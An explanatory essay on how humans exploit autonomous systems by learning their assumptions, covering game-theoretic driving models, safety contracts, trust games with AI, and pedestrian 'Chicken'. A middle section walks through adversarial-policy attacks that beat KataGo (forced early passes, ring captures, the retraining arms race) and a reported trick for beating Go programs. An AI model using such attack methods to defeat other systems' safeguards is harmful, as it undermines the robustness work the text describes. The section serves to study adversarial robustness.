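# How people and traders exploit autonomous systems by learning what those systems assume about them

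## Behaviour models and the safety proofs that depend on them

An autonomous system that shares a road or a market with people has to act on predictions of what they will do. A driverless car predicts whether the van at the junction will pull out. A trading algorithm treats other traders' orders as a sign of where the price is heading, and software that schedules airport patrols estimates which terminal an attacker would choose. People can learn what such a system assumes about them, and some exploit that knowledge.

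Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, described a simple version in a TikTok video about Waymo's driverless taxis. When she meets one at a stop sign, she goes first even if it is not her turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop", as quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*. One video doesn't show how common the habit is, and other Austin residents complain in the same article that the cars have grown pushier. But her reasoning is a clear example of exploitation, which means gaining at a system's expense by acting on knowledge of how it reacts or what it assumes. Rojas singles out Waymos because she knows what they will do, which distinguishes her from a driver who cuts off everyone. If she drove differently before the robotaxis arrived, her habit is also an example of adaptation, which is a change in other agents' behaviour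 caused by their experience of the system.

### Why a car needs a model of other people

The obvious defence is for the car to assume nothing about what the other driver will choose to do, and to keep clear of everything that driver is physically able to do in the next few seconds. Backward reachability analysis does this by computing every situation from which a crash could follow even if the car did its best to avoid one. When the car reaches the edge of that set, a safety controller takes over from the normal planner.

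Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, measured how often a car's safety controller intervenes when it guards against every possible move by a human driver. Their baseline treated a roundabout merge as a contest in which the driver might do anything, including try to crash. Over 20 simulated encounters with a reasonable driver, there were no collisions, but the controller had an override rate of 23.3. The car was then given a behaviour model, which is a description of how other agents act that a system uses to predict them or to prove something about itself. It now guarded only against moves that were likely under the model. The override rate fell to 4.7, still without a collision, and the car's score for the whole manoeuvre rose by about 28%.

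The same experiments also tested what happens when the model is wrong, using a simulated distracted driver who ignored the other car. A version that trusted its model outright had a collision rate of 25%. The full version kept checking how well the model fitted and switched to worst-case planning when it fitted poorly. It avoided every collision, but its override rate was 41.7, almost the same as the 42.1 of a car with no model.

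In the extreme form of overcaution, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the planner judges every path forward unsafe and the robot stops. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) traces one cause to cautious predictions that together cover all the free space. Better prediction alone does not solve this, because even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was about to walk would take long detours unless it also expected people to make room for it. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the trouble starts well before a full stop, and gives the example of an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. To make progress in dense traffic, a car therefore has to assume that others will make some room for it, and that assumption is already a behaviour model.

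### Best response, quantal response and level-k reasoning

The simplest behaviour model assumes that people always choose their best response, which is the action that gives them the best outcome given what others do. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes planners that compute the human's best response to each move the car could make, then pick the move that leads to the best outcome for the car. The car might edge into a lane because the planner predicts that the driver behind would rather brake than crash. This plan can fail if the driver hasn't noticed the car, doesn't want what the planner assumes, or makes a mistake.

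Real drivers have bounded rationality. They choose with limited information, attention or computation, and so they sometimes miss the best option. Quantal response, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built into an equilibrium theory in 1995, puts this into a formula. The probability that a person picks action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(λ · U(a))

where U(a) is the payoff the person expects from a, and λ (lambda) sets how sharply choice follows payoff. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. When λ is near 0, payoffs hardly matter and the person chooses almost at random. When λ is very large, the person nearly always takes the best option, and the model turns back into best response. With two options one unit of payoff apart, the better one gets 50% of the choices at λ = 0, about 73% at λ = 1 and about 95% at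 λ = 3.

A value of λ means nothing without the units of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that if an analyst multiplies all payoffs by some factor, the fitted λ shrinks by the same factor. A λ of 3 for payoffs in minutes therefore describes the same behaviour as a λ of 0.05 for payoffs in seconds. A low λ is also ambiguous, because it may describe an erratic person or a sensible person whose aims the model has wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula to help a small drone fly around someone walking. It adopts the second interpretation and treats the parameter as a measure of confidence in the model.

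There is some evidence that noisy choice describes traffic better than perfect choice. In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) used quantal response, a model of noisy choice, to simulate drivers on two large driving datasets, Waymo Open Motion and nuPlan. Their simulations matched the recorded behaviour 18% better than a baseline that assumed perfectly rational drivers.

Level-k models limit the depth of a person's reasoning instead of adding random error. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores how others will react. A level-1 driver best-responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver best-responds to level-1 drivers, and so on. Moving up a level can make a driver bolder or more cautious. *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a roundabout controller in which a level-0 driver treats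 every other car as a stationary obstacle and enters aggressively. A level-1 driver expects this and waits, while a level-2 driver expects others to wait and therefore enters.

That controller is dated, but it clearly illustrates how a car can infer which type of driver it faces. It considers two types, cautious (level 1) and aggressive (level 2). After each time step, it compares the other car's action with what each type would have done and updates the probability that the driver is aggressive. If that probability is at least one half, the car predicts that the other driver will push in and plans around that, usually by yielding. Otherwise, it predicts that the other driver will yield. In 934 of 1,000 simulated runs, both cars reached their lanes without a collision, a deadlock or a road violation. Seven people then drove the other car from a keyboard for ten runs each, and 88.6% of those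 runs succeeded.

The operators did not know how the controller worked, so the trial could not show how they would have used that knowledge. The update rule suggests they could have exploited it. The rule gives the newest observation a weight of 0.6 and all earlier observations a combined weight of 0.4. Because the threshold is one half, the car classes the other driver by the last informative move it detected, and a single aggressive move is enough for it to class the driver as aggressive. In one run, an operator accelerated towards the roundabout and the car slowed down to let the operator through. The operator then lost nerve and braked, and the car reversed its decision and went first.

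Newer systems build the same hierarchy into learned models. *ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds level-k responses to a neural network that predicts how a driving scene will unfold. The network scored 90.6 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, barely ahead of the best earlier method compared, which scored 90.4, though the gains were larger in scenes with dense interaction. Its training assumes that each action in the expert demonstrations was a best response to what the others were doing. None of these models covers everything drivers do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that even bounded rationality may leave out distraction, confusion and rule-breaking.

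### Commitment and maximin at a stop sign

An invented game illustrates the remaining terms. A driverless car and a human driver arrive at a stop sign together, and each can go or wait. The first number in each cell is the car's payoff and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **Car waits** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

The car's best response is to wait if the driver goes and to go if the driver waits. Its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case result, is to wait. The car could lose 10 by going, while waiting never leaves it below 0. The car can use this strategy without knowing what the driver wants, but here it gains nothing from it.

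Commitment means fixing one's strategy first, so that others observe it and respond. Game theorists call the player who commits the leader in a Stackelberg game, and the player who responds the follower. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies security games in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and the attacker picks a target after observing the probabilities. At the stop sign, a car that could credibly commit to going would get a payoff of 2, because the driver's best response is to wait. A car that everybody expects to wait has in effect committed to waiting, whether or not its designers meant it to, and the driver's best response is to go.

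Whether the car should commit to going depends on the behaviour model. A perfect best responder always yields, so committing is safe. A quantal responder goes anyway with probability 1/(1 + exp(10λ)), and then both lose 10. The car's expected gain from committing falls to zero when that probability is one in six, at λ ≈ 0.16. If the driver is more erratic, with a lower λ, the car should wait.

No finite λ reduces the probability of a crash to zero, so a designer who relies on quantal response has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fisac and colleagues set the limit for their drone at a 1% chance of collision. They acknowledged that even "absolute safety" would hold only according to the model.

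### What a safety proof promises

Anyone proving a safety property of an autonomous car must state the proof's assumptions. A common format is the assume-guarantee contract, which states that a system will keep a given property as long as its environment meets a given assumption. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the assumption might be that the pedestrian moves no faster than a certain speed, and the guarantee might be that the car never touches them.

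That guarantee is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A progress property, which computer scientists usually call liveness, means that something good eventually happens, such as the car getting past the crossing. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the safety property but not the progress property.

A system's guarantees of safety and of progress can rest on quite different assumptions about people. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) analyse an emergency-braking system that stops the car when an obstacle is within 10 metres (the urgent condition) and slows it when one is between 10 and 15 metres away (the warning condition). The guarantee that the car will repeatedly get moving again holds only if the road keeps clearing. An earlier version by other researchers assumed only that each condition would keep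 lifting separately. The two could then alternate forever and the car would never move, so Narter and colleagues require both to be clear at the same moment, again and again. Pedestrians who step out in steady succession would break that assumption without anybody getting hurt.

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proves similar results for a whole population of cars. Its protocol keeps the cars safe in all traffic but guarantees progress only when traffic is sparse. Both proofs require every car to follow the protocol, including comparing counts of electronic tokens, which human drivers do not carry, to settle lane-change conflicts.

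A contract has the form "assumption implies guarantee", so when the assumption fails, the contract guarantees nothing but still counts as satisfied. *ScenicProver* (2025) attaches to a contract the probability that a run of the system satisfies it. A run in which the pedestrian breaks the assumption and the car hits them therefore counts as a success. A figure of 99.9% means little unless one also knows how often the assumption holds.

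Researchers seldom spell out their assumptions about human behaviour. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet explicit assumptions about human behaviour made up less than 6% of the labels they assigned. The survey excluded research on human interaction, which must partly explain the low percentage.

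### Frequencies, response laws and physical limits

When a proof does assume something about people, the assumption can be a measured frequency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the people waiting at a kerb step out in front of an approaching car, and that the car fails to stop for one in 200 of those. The chance of hitting somebody is then one in 10,000 per pass. The 2% was counted in a particular place, around the cars driving there at the time, and the proof depends on it staying the same. Li and colleagues cite the general version of this assumption, "no distribution shift", as one that observations made while the system is in use can refute.

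A response law attributes the frequency to how people weigh time against risk. Under quantal response with two options, if 2% of pedestrians step out, λ times the payoff gap between waiting and stepping out is about 3.9. If pedestrians decide that these cars are unusually careful, stepping out will seem less dangerous. Should that halve the gap, the law predicts that 12.5% will step out, and the risk rises to one in 1,600. A calculation that treats the 2% as a constant would miss this change, but one based on the response law would account for it, provided that λ and the way people weigh time against risk don't change.

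A physical limit, such as a top running speed, does not depend on what people want or have learned, but it has to be a limit they cannot exceed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates where a pedestrian could get to at 2.8 metres per second, which it describes as fast walking. At that speed, someone three metres from the car's path reaches it in just over a second, while someone sprinting for a bus at 6 metres per second reaches it in half a second. The 2.8 figure describes how people usually cross a road, and they can exceed it by hurrying.

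A car that plans around the true limits of how pedestrians can move is again left unable to move itself. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) proposes a compromise, which is to sort recorded walks into modes of behaviour and predict where a pedestrian could go using only the records that match what that pedestrian seems to be doing. This shrinks the predicted area and gives the car room to drive. But the prediction again depends on an assumption about habit, because people in a given mode must keep walking as they did in the recordings.

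## How an agent learns a system's assumptions and profits from them

To get ahead of a Waymo at a stop sign, Riley Rojas only had to know that it would stop. Exploitation usually starts with this kind of discovery. The agent watches the system, or probes it to see how it reacts. It then infers a rule from the reactions and chooses a best response to that rule. Each later encounter tests the rule again, and the agent can correct it.

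### What makes the learning pay

In the stop-sign game, where a driver gains 2 by going first and loses 10 in a crash, it takes very little evidence to make going worthwhile. If the car waits with probability p, going is worth

2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

on average, which is positive when p is above 5/6. Suppose a newcomer to Austin thinks it equally likely that driverless cars always wait and that they wait half the time. That makes p 0.75, so the newcomer should wait. By Bayes' rule, seeing one car wait raises p to exactly 5/6, and seeing a second raises it to 0.9. Going is now worth 0.8. After five such sightings it is worth about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

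The newcomer can observe the cars' reactions from the pavement at no risk, or by rolling forward a metre with a foot on the brake at very little risk. If learning required driving into the junction, each test would risk a loss of 10, and few people would try it. The cars also have to react consistently for the driver to profit. If they waited only 80% of the time, going would be worth −0.4 on average, even to a driver who knew that figure exactly.

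Rojas can also tell a Waymo from other cars. If driverless cars looked like the rest, made up 5% of traffic and always waited, while human drivers waited half the time, an unidentified car would wait with probability 0.525. Going first would then be a bad bet, however well the driver understood robotaxis.

People have more reason to learn how a system behaves if they will meet it repeatedly. If a driver loses 10 in time and near misses while learning how the cars behave, and gains 2 from each later meeting, the driver recovers the loss at the fifth of those meetings. A visitor who will meet only one robotaxi has no reason to experiment. But people also pass on what they learn, and a visitor who has watched Rojas's video already knows how the cars behave without the lost time and near misses.

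### Fixed reactions, false lessons and late switches

Rojas exploits a fixed reaction. She doesn't have to deceive anyone, because the car will stop even if its designers know about her habit. A system that learns from experience is harder to exploit this way because it can detect the pattern and adjust, but its learning also gives people new ways to exploit it.

One way to exploit a system is to act falsely, so that it adopts a wrong model. At the roundabout described earlier, a timid driver could accelerate briefly to get the room that the car gives aggressive drivers. Spoofing misleads trading algorithms in a similar way, and attackers can mislead security software about their goals through the targets they choose. Pretending usually has a drawback. The timid driver, for instance, risks a collision and has to gain enough from the wrong model to justify that risk.

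An agent can also behave as the system predicts until the stakes are high, and then change its behavior. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm called this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem in 2007. It is hard to detect because the system's model may fit everything the agent has done so far. Tian and colleagues' car fell back on worst-case planning when its model fitted poorly, but such an agent would not have triggered that fallback before changing its behavior.

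In an invented example, an automated buying system places ten orders with the same supplier and can pay for each on delivery or in advance. Paying on delivery earns each side 30. Paying in advance earns each side 70 if the supplier delivers, but if the supplier keeps the money without delivering, the supplier earns 100 and the system earns nothing. The tenth order is twenty times the usual size, so its payoffs are twenty times as large.

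The system's behaviour model is a running estimate of the supplier's reliability. If the supplier has delivered d of n prepaid orders, the system estimates the chance of delivery as (d + 1)/(n + 2). It prepays when 70 times that chance exceeds 30, which is when the chance is above 3/7. With no history the estimate is 1/2, so the system prepays the first order.

| Supplier's plan | Supplier earns | System earns |
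|---|---|---|
| Cheat on the first order | 940 | 840 |
| Deliver every time | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| Deliver nine times, then cheat | 2,630 | 630 |

The system does worst against a supplier who builds a good record before cheating. A supplier who cheats at once gains 100, but the estimate drops to 1/3 and the system pays on delivery from then on. A supplier who delivers nine times raises the estimate to 10/11. The system then expects about 1,273 from prepaying the big order, compared with a safe 600 from paying on delivery, so it prepays. The supplier cheats, and the system loses everything it could have earned on that order. Its maximin strategy, always paying on delivery, would have earned 870.

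The switch is so damaging because the last order is so large. Over nine ordinary orders, prepaying earned the system 360 more than paying on delivery would have. One bad prepaid order costs it 30 times that order's size, so the system ends up behind its maximin total only if the last order is more than twelve times the usual size. The system bases its estimate on deliveries and ignores the supplier's gain from cheating, which jumps from 30 on an ordinary order to 600 on the last.

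Any system that gives up its maximin strategy to profit from a pattern in someone's behaviour takes a risk of this sort. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward programs that exploit those opponents' quirks while remaining open to counter-exploitation. It therefore measures exploitability, which for a set of strategies π is

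e(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ max u_i(π′_i, π_−i) − u_i(π) ]

where N is the number of players and u_i is player i's expected payoff. The bracket is the amount player i could gain by switching to a best response π′_i while everyone else carried on as before. The result is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching.

Exploitability in this technical sense is narrower than everyday exploitation. At the stop sign, a car that always waits and a driver who always goes are in a Nash equilibrium, so their exploitability is zero even though the driver gets her way every time. The measure works best for contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the board game Go.

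### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Go has too many positions to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the program, which is at least as exploitable as the opponent's win rate shows. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

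KataGo learned by playing against itself. When it looks ahead during a game, it uses its own neural network to predict the opponent's moves, so it assumes that other players play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that had a better model of its opponent. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and, when looking ahead, used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed the network any position and read the output, but they could not see its internal weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

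The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. They then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

The researchers repeated the process against the patched version and got a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

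The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Its strategy is tailored to one opponent, KataGo, and training it took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. People can learn the strategy without training a program of their own. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

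KataGo's developer explained the weakness in a comment under *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*. Ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn to judge them, and what it learns about ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over. This suggests that the assumption that opponents play like KataGo caused much of the weakness during training, because such opponents seldom steer the game towards a ring and so gave KataGo little practice at handling one.

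### Defences against an attacker who learns again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and it won none of its 50 games against one network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. Using a slightly different ring, it began winning again, taking 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

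Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training. A newly trained ring attack beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 65% of games. Another adversary learned a new attack, getting KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added both attacks to the training data, but a further ring attack still won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

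The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defender. The training did make the program harder to beat, since an attacker trained separately won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either, and a ring attack beat that program in 78% of games.

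In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, but the defences still failed because the attacker could learn again afterwards. Tseng and colleagues suggest a program that keeps updating while opponents probe it. Such a program would no longer be a fixed target, but opponents could try to teach it false lessons.

Their paper appeared at a major AI conference in 2025, and the newest network it tested is from May 2024. More recent evidence comes from Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that he said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go. The player makes messy moves, the program responds in kind, and its position slowly collapses. Ke said this works even when the program has a nine-stone handicap in its favor,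 and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo, which defeated him in 2017, if he had known the method. A livestream remark is weaker evidence than recorded games, but it matches what the researcher achieved against KataGo.

Beating a program by playing well is much harder. In July 2026 the leading South Korean player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against KataGo in which he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), after losing the first game heavily he switched to an opening that quickly filled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the second game by four and a half points and went on to win the match 2–1. Shin also learned from game to game, but he used what he learned to protect a head start, which the ring attack doesn't need.

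### Whether people take advantage of cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments on whether ordinary people would take advantage of a machine that cooperates with them. Nearly 2,000 participants in the United States played for small sums of real money against either an anonymous person or an AI. In the main experiments, participants learned that the AI was "being developed" to be sensitive to outcomes in the way people are. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same position had.

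One of the games was a trust game with the same payoffs as an ordinary order in the buying example. The first player can settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either shares, giving them 70 points each, or takes 100 and leaves the first player nothing. Second players shared with a human 75% of the time and with an AI 34% of the time. They had expected about equal cooperation from humans (79%) and AIs (83%), so mistrust does not explain the difference.

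*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 participants in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American ones.

| Country and decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| US, trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| US, Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| US, Chicken | 69% | 56% |
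| US, Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| US, Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |
| Japan, trust game, second player | 66% | 56% |
| Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at once, and each does better by defecting if the other cooperates. Stag Hunt tested whether people simply want to beat machines, because defecting against a cooperative partner puts a player ahead of the partner but loses the player 50 points. The Americans cooperated with the AI in Stag Hunt almost as often as with people, which suggests that the prospect of personal gain drove the exploitation in the other games. In Reciprocity, one player chooses after the other has taken a risk with nothing extra to gain, and most people exploited an AI that had taken that risk.

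The researchers also asked players who had exploited a cooperative partner how guilty they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 after exploiting a person and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty after exploiting a person. Guilt may restrain people in Japan, but the study found only a correlation between guilt and restraint.

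The paper concludes that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Japanese second players' cooperation rate was still ten percentage points lower with the AI than with people, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed across the two games. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. The AI's points benefited nobody in the Japanese study. In some of the American follow-up experiments, they earned money for an institution, and people still exploited the AI in the trust game, though somewhat less in Chicken.

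All these games were one-shot, so each participant made a single decision or, in Reciprocity, played one short sequence. Karpus and colleagues chose this format because reputation matters in repeated play and would have made it harder to separate mistrust from exploitation. The results show that many people are willing to exploit a cooperative machine, but the games didn't measure how quickly people learn what a particular machine will do.

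In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six played a ten-round game in which they had to put enough money into a common pot or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Groups that mixed people and machines reached the target 69% of the time, against 67% for groups of people only. But participants did not know which members were machines, so they could not single out the machines as Rojas does with Waymos. They also wrongly believed that the machines contributed less than people.

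*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when lessons spread through a population. In its simplified, one-round version of the game, machines contribute with a fixed probability, while simulated people tend to copy whoever is doing better. The chance of copying follows the same formula as quantal response with two options, so larger differences in payoff make copying more likely. Once the machines alone contribute enough to reach the target, a person who contributes gives up the contribution and gains nothing extra. When the risk of losing everything was high, the simulated people contributed much less if the machines were cooperative, and more if they were not, to make up the shortfall.

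## Why a car that always yields loses its right of way

A car that always yields gives the people around it a reason to stop giving way. The cooperative machines in Terrucha and colleagues' simulations similarly gave people a reason to contribute less. Game theorists usually model such encounters as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. A driver who swerves alone loses, but if neither swerves they crash, which is far worse for both. The stop-sign game and crossing the road in front of a car both have this structure. The payoffs below are invented and measure seconds lost, with the car's payoff first.

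| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −1 million, −1 million | 0, −5 |
| **Car waits** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

There are two stable outcomes, car first and pedestrian first. The payoffs don't determine which one occurs, but local custom often does. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of Rome, where residents walk calmly into traffic that makes tourists hesitate.

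If the pedestrian thinks there is a probability q that the car will fail to wait, going loses them 1,000,000 × q seconds on average and waiting loses them 5, so going is better only if q is below 1 in 200,000. A pedestrian who suspects that one driver in 10,000 is looking at a phone expects to lose 100 seconds by going, and so waits. If the pedestrian knows the car always yields, q is zero and they should always go. The car's best response is then to wait, so it loses 5 seconds at every meeting.

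### Millard-Ball's prediction for cities

Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, made this argument in a journal article published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians on most streets give way to cars even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car removes that fear. A good way to win the game of Chicken is to be willing to die rather than swerve, but nobody will sell a car that behaves that way. Pedestrians also gain a reason to act unpredictably, since stepping off the kerb is enough to make the car slow down.

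He imagines Manhattan in 2050 gridlocked by people crossing wherever they like, while children play basketball in residential streets. A passenger would feel surrounded by "unaccompanied five-year-old children", according to the article, as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Driverless cars might also exploit one another by cutting in, because each could count on the other to brake.

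Millard-Ball considers three possible outcomes. Cities might let pedestrians dominate busy districts and keep cars at the edge. They might put up fences and fine jaywalkers to keep traffic moving. Or people might go on driving themselves, because a human driver can still win a game of Chicken against a pedestrian and so gets there faster. He likes the prospect of streets designed for walking, and some of the behavior he predicts is pedestrians using priority the law already gives them.

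This is a thought experiment, and it has a physical limit that Millard-Ball acknowledges: the car needs room to brake. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time of t, stops within a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

where μ is the grip between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.7, that is about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call the area within this distance the crash zone, because neither side can prevent a collision there. If people keep stepping out and cars slow down in response, the zone shrinks. Stepping out closer to the car then becomes safe, which could slow traffic further.

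### Freezing is a failure of progress

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause coined the term "freezing robot problem" for robots that stop in crowds because of their own predictions. Camara and Fox use it for a car that freezes because people have learned to push in front of it, which may happen even when the car predicts everyone's movements correctly.

A frozen car keeps its safety property but loses its progress property, so a test that only counts collisions would give it a perfect score. The loss can happen quite suddenly. Suppose a car needs a gap of T seconds in which nobody steps out, and people step out at random at an average rate of r per second. Its average wait is

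(e^(rT) − rT − 1)/r

Suppose the car needs a 5-second gap to pass, and one pedestrian reaches the kerb every second on average. If a fifth of them step out and the rest let the car pass, its average wait is 3.6 seconds. If they all learn to step out, its average wait rises to 142 seconds, even though the software and the number of pedestrians are the same. Narter and colleagues' braking system could guarantee progress only if the road kept clearing, and here the car's yielding keeps the road from clearing.

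Real pedestrians have so far been much less determined. In trials of autonomous minibuses in European cities, some people learned to step out in front of the vehicles on purpose, but this happened only about once every three hours, according to Camara, Dickinson and Fox's *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle in Virtual Reality* (2021).

### Sequential Chicken

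In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) proposed a model in which the car wins some of these encounters. They called it Sequential Chicken because it replaces the single decision with a series of them. For *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the model on a real vehicle, using the rules below.

The car and the pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, each along a line of boxes. The car is y boxes from the point and the pedestrian is x boxes from it. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move SLOW (one box) or FAST (two boxes). They crash if both are in box 0 or box 1 at the same time. The crash area is two boxes long so that a FAST move can't jump over it. Neither side can stop, swerve or signal, so the game always ends.

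The value of a state, v(y, x), is the pair of average payoffs that the two sides get if both play well from there on. It depends on the four states that the next turn can lead to:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Car FAST** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

This is an ordinary two-by-two game, and v(y, x) is what each side gets at the game's Nash equilibrium. The calculation starts next to the crossing point, where the outcomes are known, and works outwards.

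The nearest states can be solved by hand. Let a turn last one second, so that each SLOW turn costs half a second compared with going FAST, and let a crash cost 100 seconds, the figure that Soni and Fox gave their vehicle. At (2, 2) every combination of moves puts both sides in the crash boxes, so each loses 100. One step further out, at (3, 3), the payoffs are:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
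|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | −100.5, −100.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| **Car FAST** | 0, −0.5 | −100, −100 |

If the car and the pedestrian both choose SLOW, they arrive at (2, 2) and crash a turn later. If both choose FAST, they crash at once. They avoid a crash only if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that the car chooses SLOW. The pedestrian loses 100(1 − p) seconds on average by going FAST and 0.5 + 100p by going SLOW. The two losses are equal when p is 0.4975, and because the game is symmetric, the pedestrian also chooses SLOW with that probability. Each side then loses 50.25 seconds on average.

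At (4, 4), two FAST moves lead to (2, 2) and cost each side 100. Two SLOW moves lead to (3, 3) and cost 0.5 + 50.25 = 50.75. If only the pedestrian slows down, they reach (2, 3), where the pedestrian has to slow down again to avoid a crash and so loses 1 second in total. The pedestrian's two options are equally good when

100(1 − p) = 1(1 − p) + 50.75p

which gives p ≈ 0.66 and an average loss of about 34 seconds. Continuing outwards, each side chooses SLOW about 58% of the time at (8, 8), 41% at (12, 12) and only about 10% at (16, 16). Both sides therefore start boldly and become more willing to yield as they get closer. As soon as one slows down and the other doesn't, the contest is over and the faster one passes first.

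The car can't remove the remaining risk by always choosing SLOW at the last moment, because a pedestrian who knew this would choose FAST and win every time. The risk of a crash over the whole encounter is still small, about 0.4% starting from (16, 16). It is roughly inversely proportional to the penalty assigned to a crash, so a penalty of a million seconds would bring it to around one in a few million, provided the two sides start far enough apart.

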